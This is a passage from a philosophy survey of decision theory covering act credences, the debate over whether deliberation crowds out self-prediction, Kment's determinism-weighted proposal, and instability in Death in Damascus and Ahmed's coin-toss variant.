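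The crystal ball analogy supports taking one box only while the contents are hidden. Once the agent can see the million, seeing it plays the role of the crystal ball, and the agent's choice can't provide better evidence that the money is there.

A causalist can use bilking to answer Price and Liu's question about why causes matter. If people who see the contents can act against the prediction without changing what is in the box, their acts don't control the contents, and it is hard to see how not looking would give them that control. An evidentialist can reply that a crystal ball would let people do the same with ordinary causes. Someone who saw in the ball that a match would burn could refuse to strike it, yet striking matches does light them. This reply shows that a correlation can be real even if foreknowledge would break it, but the two cases still differ, because refusing to strike the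 match leaves it unlit, while taking both boxes doesn't change whether the million is there.

Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem excludes knowledge of the prediction. If the agent knew the prediction, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does in either case. An evidentialist can accept this without contradiction, since what it is rational to do often depends on what one knows. But Pollock's objection about the gene test applies here too, since the agent knows before learning the prediction that they would want both boxes whatever it was.

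## Whether a deliberating agent can predict the act

An agent who can't see into the opaque box may still try to guess the prediction from their own inclination. If the scanner recorded only which way they leaned at nine o'clock, they just have to remember that. But if they know only that the predictor is usually right about the final choice, they first have to estimate how likely they are to act on their inclination.

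The answer is an act credence, which is the probability an agent assigns to performing one of the options they are still considering. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate about both acts, and let *x* be the agent's act credence for taking one box. Then

P(full) = 0.9 × *x* + 0.1 × (1 − *x*) = 0.1 + 0.8 × *x*.

An agent who thinks they are 75% likely to take one box should be 70% confident that the opaque box is full. By the same formula, an agent who is 70% confident that the box is full is committed to thinking they are 75% likely to take one box.

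In Newcomb's problem, an agent can choose without an act credence, which is the probability they assign to their own act. EDT needs only the probability that the box is full given each act, and in CDT the probability that the box is full cancels out when the agent compares the acts. In Death in Damascus, the probability that Death is in a given city doesn't cancel out, so a follower of CDT who tries to work it out from their own leaning needs an act credence. Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi argue that deliberating agents should not have act credences.

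### The weak and strong theses

Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes two versions of this claim. On the weak thesis, agents can't be certain what they will choose while they are still deliberating. On the strong thesis, they assign no probability to their current options, though Levi allows them to predict other people's choices and their own later ones.

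The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for anything the act is evidence about, since the reverse calculation above would turn them into a probability for the act. A player who trusts the predictor would therefore not assign any probability to whether the opaque box is full. This does not apply to a player whose lean screens off the act, because their confidence that the box is full then implies nothing about what they will do.

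Levi concludes in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's accuracy to be the probability of the act given the prediction. Suppose 90% of people do what the predictor wrote, whichever act that was. If the predictor writes "one box" half the time, 90% of the people who take one box find the million. If the predictor writes it 1% of the time, 10.8% of people take one box and only about 8% of those find the million. EDT therefore needs a probability for each prediction, which implies a probability for the agent's own act.

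The difficulty disappears if the accuracy is given separately for the people who perform each act, as in Neal's condition, because EDT can then use it directly. Levi accepts theories that use only the probabilities of outcomes given acts.

### Betting on one's own act

Decision theorists often measure confidence by bets. If you would buy or sell a $200 bet for $90, meaning a bet that pays $200 if you win, your probability of winning it is 0.45. Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for your own acts. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, you prefer *B* to *A*, but would do *A* for a gain of more than $4. You would accept a bet on *A* that costs $10 and pays $15, because you could then do *A* and gain $5. You would refuse one that costs $4 and pays $6, because a gain of $2 is too small. Both bets have the same odds, so your answers show what it would take to make you do *A*, not how likely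 you think you are to do it.

Levi's argument uses a single bet. Suppose you prefer taking both boxes, and someone offers you a bet that pays $100 if you do.

1. You can now combine either act with accepting or refusing the bet.
2. Taking both boxes and accepting is best at any price below $100, and no worse than refusing at exactly $100.
3. If your betting odds are your probabilities, you are certain to take both boxes.
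4. By the weak thesis, taking one box is then no longer an option for you.

The same reasoning would remove every option that a rational agent would reject. A theory of rational choice could then never rule out anything an agent was able to do. Levi gives up the act credence to avoid this result.

Levi says Rabinowicz misread him and Spohn as claiming that having act credences is incoherent. According to Levi, an agent can coherently have them, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon", because the agent couldn't use them to calculate expected values or set fair odds. The argument applies only if credences and betting odds coincide, and Levi admits that he had not said so explicitly in his earlier presentations.

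Rabinowicz also objects to the third step. He grants that you would choose to take both boxes and accept the bet together, but denies that this reveals your betting odds on the act. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate while unsure whether they will change lanes. Similarly, you might be willing to take both boxes and accept the bet, but not to accept the bet while unsure what you will do. Levi replies that if the combination is an option, you can't doubt that choosing it would bring it about. If you have doubts, he argues, you are viewing your act as a spectator would, and nobody denies that spectators can assign probabilities.

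This reply works if the agent bets and acts at the same moment, but an agent with an hour to think might accept a bet at half past nine and change their mind by ten. Levi's argument also starts with an agent who knows which option they prefer, and the agent may spend much of the hour finding that out.

Rabinowicz accepts that offering a bet can make the act more likely, and so disturb what the bet is meant to measure. He concludes that bets are a poor measure of act credences, not that there are no credences to measure. He suggests instead that you agree to a price before learning whether you must buy or sell the bet. Suppose the bet pays $100 if you take one box, and you think you are 70% likely to do so. At $60 you might have to sell too cheaply, and at $80 you might have to pay too much, so $70 is the only safe price. Since you don't know whether you will buy or sell, the agreement gives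 you no reason to favour either act. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about which side they will get.

### What act credences are for

Spohn also argues that "probabilities of acts play no role in decision making", because people choose the act they like best, however likely they are to perform it.

Rabinowicz replies that even if act credences were useless, that would not be a reason to give them up. Someone may have good evidence in the morning about what they will choose in the afternoon, and starting to deliberate does not discredit that evidence. He also thinks act credences have uses. They can help people decide which options deserve serious thought, since there is little point in considering an unattractive option that one will probably reject. They also help to explain why an agent may keep wavering in Death in Damascus.

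Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis that rational agents can't assign probabilities to the acts they are deliberating about. If the thesis were true, people would have a gap in their probabilities every time they deliberated rationally. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of a state given an act, and the usual definition, P(*S* | *A*) = P(*S* and *A*) / P(*A*), gives no value when P(*A*) is missing. Rabinowicz thinks EDT could survive by treating conditional probabilities as basic, though Jeffrey's original version also assigns unconditional probabilities to acts.

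James Joyce goes further and argues that deliberation requires agents to have credences about their own acts. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes his model, in which deciding on an act involves coming to believe that one will do it. As an option begins to look better, the agent becomes more confident of deciding on it, and deliberation normally ends in certainty. The belief helps to make itself true, so it isn't wishful thinking. Joyce agrees with Spohn that "I will probably do this" is no reason to do it, so an act's probability must not enter the calculation of its utility.

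Joyce also holds that free agents' beliefs about a present choice need not match earlier evidence of what they will do. Liu and Price think this brings him very close to Levi. Levi uses "prediction" for a belief based on ordinary evidence, and denies that deliberating agents can predict their acts in that sense. Joyce counts the belief involved in an intention as a prediction, but agrees that it doesn't rest on ordinary evidence. On both views, agents normally learn what they will do by deciding. Liu and Price compare this to being asked whether you believe it is raining, which you answer by checking the weather rather than by studying your own mind.

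Liu and Price are persuasive about the moment of decision, but an agent may start deliberating an hour earlier. They acknowledge that an agent who has partly formed an intention can use it as evidence before thinking further. An agent does this when they notice an inclination at nine and wonder whether it will last until ten, and neither Levi's nor Joyce's view seems to rule it out.

### Reasons and evidence

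In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes asking whether you will lose a match from asking whether to lose it. The first question calls for evidence, such as your opponent's record, and the second calls for reasons to lose on purpose. Answering either one can leave you expecting to lose, but evidence that you will lose, however strong, is not a decision to lose.

The two questions still affect each other. Someone might throw a match because they expect to lose anyway and want to save their strength. Hieronymi also challenges the weak thesis directly, arguing that you can be certain what you will decide before you decide it. Suppose a friend who knows you well assures you that you will adopt a child, and you believe this but don't yet see your reasons the way your friend expects you to. You still have to make the decision, and you can keep trusting your friend as you come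 to see those reasons.

The distinction also limits how far agents may ignore evidence about themselves. Recall the 600 people who leaned towards one box, of whom 420 kept to it and 400 had full boxes. The box was full for 90.5% of those who took one box and 11.1% of those who took both. Someone with a 70% act credence for one box gets

0.7 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.111 ≈ 0.667,

which matches the 400 full boxes. If all 600 ignored the record and felt certain of taking one box, they would each be 90.5% confident of a full box, and 200 of them would find it empty. They may reasonably set the record aside when asking what to do, but not when estimating what the predictor wrote, because the predictor did not set it aside.

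Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes a position between Levi's and Hájek's, on which deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't eliminate it. In one example, two people want to run a marathon. The first has kept only 30% of past exercise resolutions. The second will certainly train, but must win a place in a lottery with a 30% chance of success. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first person can resolve to succeed, while the second can't resolve to win the lottery. Vavova thinks that treating the two chances alike would mean treating something that is up to you as if it weren't. Your record still matters, because it shows how hard the task will be and what help you might need.

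Vavova suggests two ways a deliberating agent could assign a probability to their own success. They might be more confident than the 30% record supports, or they might keep the 30% figure but hold it less firmly. The example of the 600 people counts against the first option, since a whole group can't beat its own record just by expecting to. The second option avoids this problem, though Vavova leaves the details open.

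### Whether a predicted act is a choice

Even if agents can predict their own acts, a reliably predicted act may not be a choice. Jeffrey came to think that Newcomb problems are not real decisions, because agents with so much evidence linking their acts to states of the world cannot see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that agents can create new evidence about their acts by making up their minds, and that this evidence can outweigh the earlier correlations. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and are counterexamples to EDT.

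In November 2025, a contributor to an online forum made a broader version of the objection, arguing that you don't perform an act freely if someone can predict it better than chance however hard you try to prevent it. Suppose you would lose $100,000 if someone correctly predicted which side of the bed you would get out of on more than 75% of days for a month. You could protect yourself by tossing a coin each morning, which would leave the predictor only about a 0.3% chance of winning over 30 days. If the predictor wins anyway, you evidently couldn't make yourself unpredictable. The contributor concludes that Newcomb's players should take both boxes if they are free, and have nothing to decide if they are not.

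The bed example shows a lack of control only because you are trying to be unpredictable. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem wants the predictor to foresee it, and Nozick's rules leave the opaque box empty for players who plan to randomise. The contributor accepts that a correct prediction that you will get out of bed at all doesn't make getting up unfree, since you weren't trying to falsify the prediction. The same seems true of most Newcomb players. Only a contrapredictive agent, who tries to falsify the prediction, would test the predictor in the way the argument requires.

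A choice can also be predictable because the person has good reasons for it. In Maoz and colleagues' donation experiment, people's earlier ratings predicted their choices well only when the choices affected the donations. It would be strange to conclude from this predictability that the decisions with consequences weren't really choices.

Hieronymi identifies a further mistake, assuming that a certain outcome doesn't depend on the decision. Whether you develop a disease may be uncertain, with a 30% chance, and yet beyond your control. But you may be certain that you will take a job because you are certain that you will decide to take it. It would then be foolish to skip the decision on the grounds that the outcome is settled.

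One might still think it safe to ignore the possibility that one isn't free, since nothing one decides would matter in that case. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives an example that tells against this, in reply to a 2016 argument of Joyce's that agents whose acts are already determined face no real choice. You are almost sure that determinism is true and must bet on whether it is:

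| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

If only undetermined choices count, you should ignore the middle column and bet against determinism to win $1. Kment finds this plainly wrong.

### Kment's proposal

Kment thinks determinism affects which decision theory an agent should use, whether or not it affects freedom. He starts from a case of Ahmed's in which you are certain of determinism and choose whether to raise your arm:

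| | Past and laws require you to keep it down | Past and laws require you to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You can't influence the past or the laws, and raising your arm pays $9 more in either column, so under standard CDT you should raise it. But if you raise it, the past and the laws must have required that, and you lose $1, whereas you win $1 if you keep it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down.

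Kment calls the facts that your decision doesn't causally influence the unaffected facts. They include the laws of nature and, unless causes can work backwards, the past. He argues that you should evaluate each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it. If you are certain that they determine your act, assuming that they allow one box amounts to assuming that you will take one box, so you should reason as EDT recommends. If you are certain that they leave both acts open, the assumption adds nothing, and you should follow CDT. If you are unsure, an option's value is a weighted average:

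value = *w* × (its value under EDT if determined) + (1 − *w*) × (its value under CDT if not determined).

Here *w* is the probability that the unaffected facts determine your act, given that they allow this option.

Suppose a predictor is 99% accurate and an agent thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine the act, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If the agent is certain that those facts don't determine the act, the expected value is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

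Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the unaffected facts determine the act, and that they would be equally likely to determine either one. The facts then allow taking one box in the 99% of cases where both acts are open and in half of the remaining 1%, so *w* is 0.005/0.995, or about 0.5%. The same weight applies to taking both boxes. Taking one box is then worth about $502,500 and taking both about $498,500, so even a slight suspicion of determinism justifies taking one box. This calculation also needs an act credence, because the agent must judge how likely each act is if determinism is true. On Levi's strong thesis, the agent couldn't supply that figure.

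One objection to Kment's proposal is that it gives too much weight to a tiny difference in probability. Suppose you are certain that the unaffected facts make one of the acts 99.99% likely without determining it. On this proposal, you should then take both boxes, for a gain of $1,000. If you become certain that those facts make the act inevitable, you should take one box, for a gain of $979,000. Kment replies that we should expect this jump. If both acts are open, assuming that you could take one box gives you no information about the opaque box, but if only one act is open, the same assumption makes it 99% likely that the box is full.

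This explains where the jump comes from, but it may not satisfy someone who doubts that so much should depend on it. No scanner could distinguish an act that was 99.99% likely from an inevitable one, and the predictor may be equally accurate in both cases.

If the nine o'clock scanner read only the agent's inclination, the proposal makes no difference once the agent has noticed that inclination. The act then gives even an agent who is certain of determinism no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Whether determinism is true matters to the choice only when the predictor has used something that the agent doesn't know.

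## Death in Damascus when the agent's leaning reveals the prediction

In Death in Damascus, an agent who follows CDT has to estimate where Death will be, and the agent's own leaning may be the best clue. How strong that clue is depends on whether Death read only the leaning or foresaw the final choice.

As before, survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1.

Suppose Death reads which way agents lean at nine o'clock, gets 90% of the leanings right, and goes to whichever city the reading shows. An agent who remembers leaning towards staying is 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Then

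U(stay) = 0.1 × 10 = 1

U(flee) = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.

An agent who leaned towards staying should flee. EDT also recommends fleeing, because Death read only the leaning and the choice is no further evidence of where Death is. An agent who leaned towards fleeing should stay, since staying is then worth 9 and fleeing 0.

If everyone reasons like this, Death catches only one agent in ten. The readings are just as reliable as before, but nobody acts on their lean, so *k* is 0 and the earlier formula gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

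The agent needs to switch only once. After switching, the agent leans towards fleeing, but Death never read this later leaning, so it gives no reason to switch back. Death could do better by expecting the switch and going to the city the agent switches to, but an agent who knew that should follow the original leaning.

### When every leaning counts against itself

Now suppose that Death foresees the final choice and is 90% accurate about both cities. A follower of EDT stays, since staying is worth 1 and fleeing 0. A follower of CDT needs to know how likely it is that Death is in Damascus. Call this probability *d*. Then

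U(stay) = 10 × (1 − *d*)

U(flee) = 9 × *d* − (1 − *d*) = 10 × *d* − 1.

The two are equal when 20 × *d* = 11, so *d* = 0.55. Above that, fleeing is better, and below it, staying is.

Setting aside Levi's and Spohn's doubts about act credences, let *x* be the agent's act credence for staying. Death is in Damascus with probability 0.9 if the agent stays and 0.1 if the agent flees, so

*d* = 0.9 × *x* + 0.1 × (1 − *x*) = 0.1 + 0.8 × *x*.

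Setting this equal to 0.55 gives *x* = 0.5625. At that point, both acts are worth 4.5.

| Act credence for staying | Probability that Death is in Damascus | U(stay) | U(flee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5625 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 7 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 9 | 0 |

The more confident an agent is of staying in Damascus, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. The two options look equally good when the agent is slightly more likely to stay than to flee. Because the journey is a burden, fleeing is worthwhile only if Damascus is the more dangerous city, and it is more dangerous only if the agent is more likely to stay there.

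The instability depends on Death being accurate enough. For an accuracy *R* above one half, the balance point is at *x* = 0.5 + 0.05 / (2*R* − 1). This gives 0.55 for a perfect predictor, 0.6 at an accuracy of 75%, and 0.75 at 60%. At 55% it reaches 1. Below that accuracy, Death poses no problem for CDT, because the agent can be sure of staying and still think it the better choice. The difference in danger is too small to justify the journey.

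At 90%, neither act is ratifiable, because someone who has decided to stay thinks fleeing is better by 7, and someone who has decided to flee thinks staying is better by 9. Lu points out in *On Dicing with Death* that this result doesn't require act credences. Agents only need to suppose they have made each choice and ask what they would then believe about Death.

Gibbard and Harper thought the instability was a peculiarity of the case, not a fault in CDT. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) replies that this doesn't much help someone who has to decide what to do.

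### Deliberating towards a balance

Skyrms's model of deliberation, which made one-boxers get stuck in Newcomb's problem, at least leads somewhere here. Applied to CDT, it works like this:

1. The agent starts with an act credence for staying and works out how likely it is that Death is in Damascus.
2. The agent calculates the expected utility of staying and of fleeing.
3. The agent compares each with the status quo, which is the average of the two, weighted by the act credences.
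4. The agent becomes more confident of doing whichever act is better than the status quo.
5. The agent updates the probability that Death is in Damascus and returns to step 2. Deliberation ends when neither act is better than the status quo.

Deliberation ends in a state called a deliberational equilibrium. Skyrms says that rules that follow the fourth step "seek the good". They determine which way the act credence should move but not how far.

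Suppose an agent starts out 90% sure of staying, and shifts the act credence by 0.1 for every unit by which one act looks better than the other:

| Round | Act credence for staying | U(stay) | U(flee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

In the first round, the status quo is worth 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 2.34. Fleeing is worth much more, so the agent shifts towards it and overshoots. The swings then shrink, and the act credence approaches 0.5625. An agent who moved in steps half as large would reach that value without overshooting, but one who shifted by more than 0.125 per unit would overshoot further each time. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that continuous adjustment always reaches equilibrium in this problem, but adjustment in separate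 steps may need damping.

Joyce argues that agents should not act on the first calculation alone, because they should use all the freely available, relevant evidence before they choose. This includes how good the options currently look. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) illustrates the point with an agent who values survival at $1,000, can flee for $1, and faces a Death who never errs. The agent starts out 90% sure of staying, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899.

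These values give the agent two reasons to reconsider. An agent who believes they are rational shouldn't be 90% sure of choosing the option that looks $799 worse, so they should become more confident of fleeing. And if they are more likely to flee, Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, which changes the values. On Joyce's view, the agent must keep taking in such evidence until there is none left, which happens here when they are 50.05% confident of staying.

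Arntzenius reaches the same equilibrium for a different reason. He wants rational people to be able to make decisions they can't foresee regretting, and anyone who settles on one city will immediately wish they had chosen the other. He also finds it awkward to describe an ideally rational person as starting with the wrong credences and correcting them. He therefore says such a person must always be in equilibrium, and treats the step-by-step model as a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists.

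### What to do when the options are tied

An agent in equilibrium knows how likely they are to stay, but still has to choose a city. Each city is worth 4.5, so CDT gives no reason to prefer either one.

Joyce says the agent may pick either city, or toss a coin with any bias. On Armendt's reading, Arntzenius recommends a mixed act, here staying with probability 0.5625 and fleeing with probability 0.4375. Soares and Levinstein also assume that agents will choose with something like a mental coin weighted to match their credences, because the credences should be well calibrated. If people who gave themselves about a 50% chance of staying stayed 90% of the time, they would have missed some evidence about themselves.

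The mixed act may only postpone the regret that Arntzenius wanted to avoid. As Plommer points out, the agent will eventually find themselves going to one city, and will then expect Death to be there. Joyce and Armendt don't think foreseeing such regret makes a choice irrational.

Armendt proposes a simpler view, on which CDT recommends whatever looks best given the agent's beliefs at the time, even if the agent hasn't reached equilibrium. In the table above, someone who has to act in the first round should flee, and someone who has to act in the second should stay. If the agent does reach equilibrium, both cities are permissible.

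Armendt developed this view in reply to Andy Egan, who had offered unstable cases as counterexamples to CDT. In one of them, Mary is considering shooting her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, so most people who shoot miss. Mary doesn't expect to shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit. If she is 80% sure of hitting, shooting has an expected value of 6 and CDT recommends it. Egan objects that shooting is irrational, because if Mary decides to shoot, she should expect to miss.

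According to Armendt, Egan applies a recommendation based on Mary's old beliefs to a decision she makes with new ones. Once she is, say, 80% sure she would miss, shooting is worth −6 and CDT recommends not shooting. But deciding not to shoot is evidence that she lacks the lesion, which makes shooting look better again. Armendt thinks the intuition that she should refrain comes from arbitrarily stopping this reasoning after one step.

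This seems a fair reply to the charge that CDT tells people to do what they expect to turn out badly. It also suits people with limited time, since calculating an equilibrium can be very hard when there are many options and uneven payoffs. Joyce would probably agree that people may stop early if thinking longer has drawbacks. For problems like Death in Damascus, Armendt suggests a shortcut that all three views can accept, which is to simply pick an option as soon as you see that deliberation is heading for a tie.

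A Death who foresees the final choice, however, catches 90% of agents whether they stop deliberating and act in the first round, in the second round or at equilibrium.

### What indecision is worth

Plommer thinks that Skyrms and Arntzenius miscalculate the value of a mixed act. He illustrates the mistake with two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. Betting $100 that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is betting $100 that he is a dog. But if you agree to bet on "dog" if Tom turns out to be a cat, and on "cat" if Tom turns out to be a dog, you are certain to lose. This combined bet isn't worth the average of the two bets, because whatever determines which bet you make also determines whether you win it.

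A mixed act has the same problem if Death foresees where the agent will actually go. In equilibrium, the agent is 55% sure that Death is in Damascus, which makes each city worth 4.5. But if the agent ends up staying, the probability that Death is in Damascus is 0.9, so on average the mixed act pays

0.5625 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.5625.

Going straight to either city looks almost 4 units better than that. But as soon as the agent settles on one, its value falls to 1 or 0 and the other looks better. Plommer shows that no decision, mixed or unmixed, is ratifiable in such cases. He concludes that rationality can't require a ratifiable decision, since people can't be obliged to do the impossible. He tentatively accepts Joyce's view of what agents should believe at the end of deliberation, but thinks they should then choose one of the cities outright.

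The mixed act works better if Death foresees only the odds. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the agent is more likely to choose, and goes to Damascus 55% of the time if the odds are exactly even. An agent who stays in Damascus with probability one half then survives half the time. Both cities and the mixed act are worth 4.5, so the agent has no reason to change the mixed act. Plommer gives a similar example with a game show host and two boxes.

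Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, makes a similar objection to Skyrms. Schwarz treats indecision as a state of mind that leads to one act or another by something like chance. If Death can foresee which act that will be, remaining undecided may be far worse than making up one's mind. Suppose Death is always right about people who remain undecided but only 60% accurate about people who make a firm decision. A firm decision then gives a 40% chance of survival, and indecision gives none. But a firm decision to go to either city isn't ratifiable, because anyone who makes it will think the other city offers a 60% chance of survival.

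Schwarz considers several responses. Perhaps every choice is irrational in such a case, or decision theory doesn't cover it, or there is no definite answer, or the theory needs a backup rule for choosing among unratifiable options. Schwarz is tempted to say that the agent should make a firm decision, and that it doesn't matter which.

A commenter on the post replied that an equilibrium exists even if indecision counts as a third option. In this equilibrium, the agent gives indecision a probability of 0 and each city a probability of one half. But an agent split evenly between the cities is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. The commenter concluded that indecision shouldn't count as an option. Schwarz agreed, but maintained that a theory recommending indecision must still take its drawbacks into account.

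Ratifiable acts can also look terrible. In another of Schwarz's examples, the god Dionysos has probably foreseen whether you will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs:

| | Predicted: Aleppo | Predicted: Damascus | Predicted: Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Going to Homs means torture, but if Dionysos predicted that choice, he will release poison gas in Aleppo and Damascus. So someone who has decided on Homs will be glad they did, while someone who has decided on Aleppo or Damascus will wish they had chosen the other of those two. Homs is the only ratifiable choice, yet most people would surely rather risk losing 1 unit than expect to lose 20. Schwarz sees that one could defend Homs the way people defend taking both boxes, but isn't sure one should. If agents may choose an unratifiable act when nothing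 is ratifiable, it is hard to see why they must choose Homs here just because it is ratifiable.

### Huttegger's method in Damascus

Huttegger's model, in which reflection gradually removes the correlation between act and prediction, made EDT and CDT agree in Newcomb's problem. Khan shows why it doesn't reliably do so here. Let *p* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays, and *p*′ the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent flees. For a follower of EDT,

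V(stay) = 10 × *p*

V(flee) = 9 × (1 − *p*′) − *p*′ = 9 − 10 × *p*′.

Staying and fleeing are equally good when *p* + *p*′ = 0.9. Staying is better if the sum is higher, and fleeing is better if it is lower.

During reflection, *p* and *p*′ move towards each other. Khan thinks they most plausibly meet in the middle, because the agent has no reason to trust one more than the other. Each then moves by the same amount, so their sum never changes. If Death is 90% accurate about both cities, *p* starts at 0.1 and *p*′ at 0.9. Their sum stays at 1 as both move to 0.5, so the agent becomes certain of staying. CDT leaves the agent only 56.25% confident of staying.

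The agent can end up choosing to flee if Death is less accurate about people who flee. If Death is 95% accurate about people who stay and 75% accurate about people who flee, *p* is 0.05 and *p*′ is 0.75. Their sum is 0.8, so the agent becomes certain of fleeing.

In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding condition depends on the difference between two probabilities. As the agent reflects, that difference shrinks until taking both boxes looks better. The condition in Death in Damascus depends instead on the sum of the two probabilities, which reflection need not change.

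For Huttegger's method to reproduce the causal equilibrium, the agent would have to finish with exactly the right act credence. If the probabilities meet in the middle, this happens only if their sum is 0.9 from the start and the agent already has that act credence, so deliberation achieves nothing. If they move unequally, the agent's act credence has to reach the right value at just the moment when the probabilities meet. Khan finds such agreement forced. (Khan takes the target to be a 0.474 probability of fleeing, though the stated payoffs and a 99% accurate Death give about 0.449. The argument works with either figure.)

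Khan's assumption that the probabilities meet in the middle is reasonable if reflection tells the agent nothing about which way Death's prediction went. It fails if the agent notices a lean that Death has read. If the agent leaned towards staying, Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does now, so *p* stays at 0.1 and *p*′ falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Their sum drops to 0.2, and the agent flees. EDT and CDT agree in that case, but the reason is what the agent has learned about the lean, not reflection in general.

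### Paying for a coin

In 2014, Ahmed added a merchant to the story. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin to decide whether the agent goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus. Death may foresee that the agent will accept the offer but can't foresee how the coin will land. Ahmed presented the case as a counterexample to CDT in "Dicing with Death", and other philosophers call the case by that title.

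Ahmed's version has no cost for fleeing, but keeping that cost doesn't change the argument. Wherever Death is, the coin gives the agent an even chance of each city, so

U(toss) = ½ × 10 × (1 − *d*) + ½ × (10 × *d* − 1) − fee = 4.5 − fee.

Before the fee, the toss is worth the average of U(stay) and U(flee). These always add up to 9, so the toss is worth 4.5, and either staying or fleeing must be worth at least that much. For a follower of CDT, the toss is therefore never worth a fee.

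A follower of EDT compares the toss with what usually happens to people who choose for themselves. If Death's predictions are 90% accurate, staying is worth 1 and fleeing 0, so EDT recommends the toss for any fee below 3.5. Half the people who accept the offer survive, compared with a tenth of those who refuse it.

The same averaging leads CDT to turn down guaranteed money. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) describes a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which you may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take one of the boxes, the other contains the full $100, and if the predictor foresaw that you would take the envelope, each box contains $50. Since the expected contents of the boxes add up to $100, at least one box always has expected contents of $50 or more, so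 CDT prefers it to the envelope.

Solomon argues that a version of CDT that allows for risk aversion can recommend the envelope, because it offers a sure gain. But this argument doesn't apply to Ahmed's coin, which leaves the agent with just as much risk of dying. Tossing it lowers the chance of death from 1 to one half if Death is in the city the agent would otherwise have chosen, but raises it from 0 to one half if Death is in the other city. Solomon thinks it is reasonable to be indifferent at equilibrium. This defends indifference to a free toss, but an indifferent agent won't pay a fee for one.

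Lu accepts Ahmed's calculation but denies that paying is the only rational choice. An agent who can randomise for free has no reason to pay for a coin toss. If she would have paid the merchant a penny, she could flip the penny instead. Ahmed's objection therefore works only if Death can foresee any choice the agent makes unaided, including an arbitrary pick between tied options, but cannot foresee how the merchant's coin will land.

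Lu doubts that this combination makes sense. Death might extrapolate from the agent's past behaviour, but yesterday's meeting with Death has probably changed the agent's plans, and the agent has no record of earlier meetings. Or Death might simulate the agent's reasoning, but Lu thinks the simulation would only show that the agent ends up undecided. The tie then breaks in a way that looks random even to the agent.

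However, something can look random to the agent and still be predictable. Neal describes someone who takes one box if the digits of their phone number have an even sum. They don't know the result until they add the digits, but anyone who has the number can work it out in advance. A Death who simulated the agent's whole brain might similarly foresee how the agent would break the tie. Lu's doubts are stronger against a Death who read only an early leaning, since that leaning may be unrelated to how the agent later breaks a tie.

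Lu also tries to explain away the intuition that one should pay for the coin, using two penalty-kick cases. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and you have a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches your movements as you kick, you should use the gadget, as CDT implies, because it makes those movements useless for predicting the shot. But if the goalkeeper commits to a side when you walk onto the pitch and then closes their eyes, Lu thinks the gadget only gives you a scar. Lu believes that people want to pay for the coin because they imagine a goalkeeper who is still watching, whereas Death has already committed.

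The example won't persuade a follower of EDT. If the goalkeeper with closed eyes saves 99% of ordinary penalties, players who use the gadget will score about half the time, and players who don't will score about once in a hundred attempts. Lu admits that followers of CDT would do badly in such a case and compares it to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor rewards people for choosing irrationally.

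Schwarz's earlier blog post *Dicing with death* gives a more useful way to judge Ahmed's example. It asks separately whether Death can foresee the coin and whether Death can foresee how an undecided agent will break a tie. If fleeing is free and Death's predictions are otherwise perfect, the average payoffs appear to be:

| What Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
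| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

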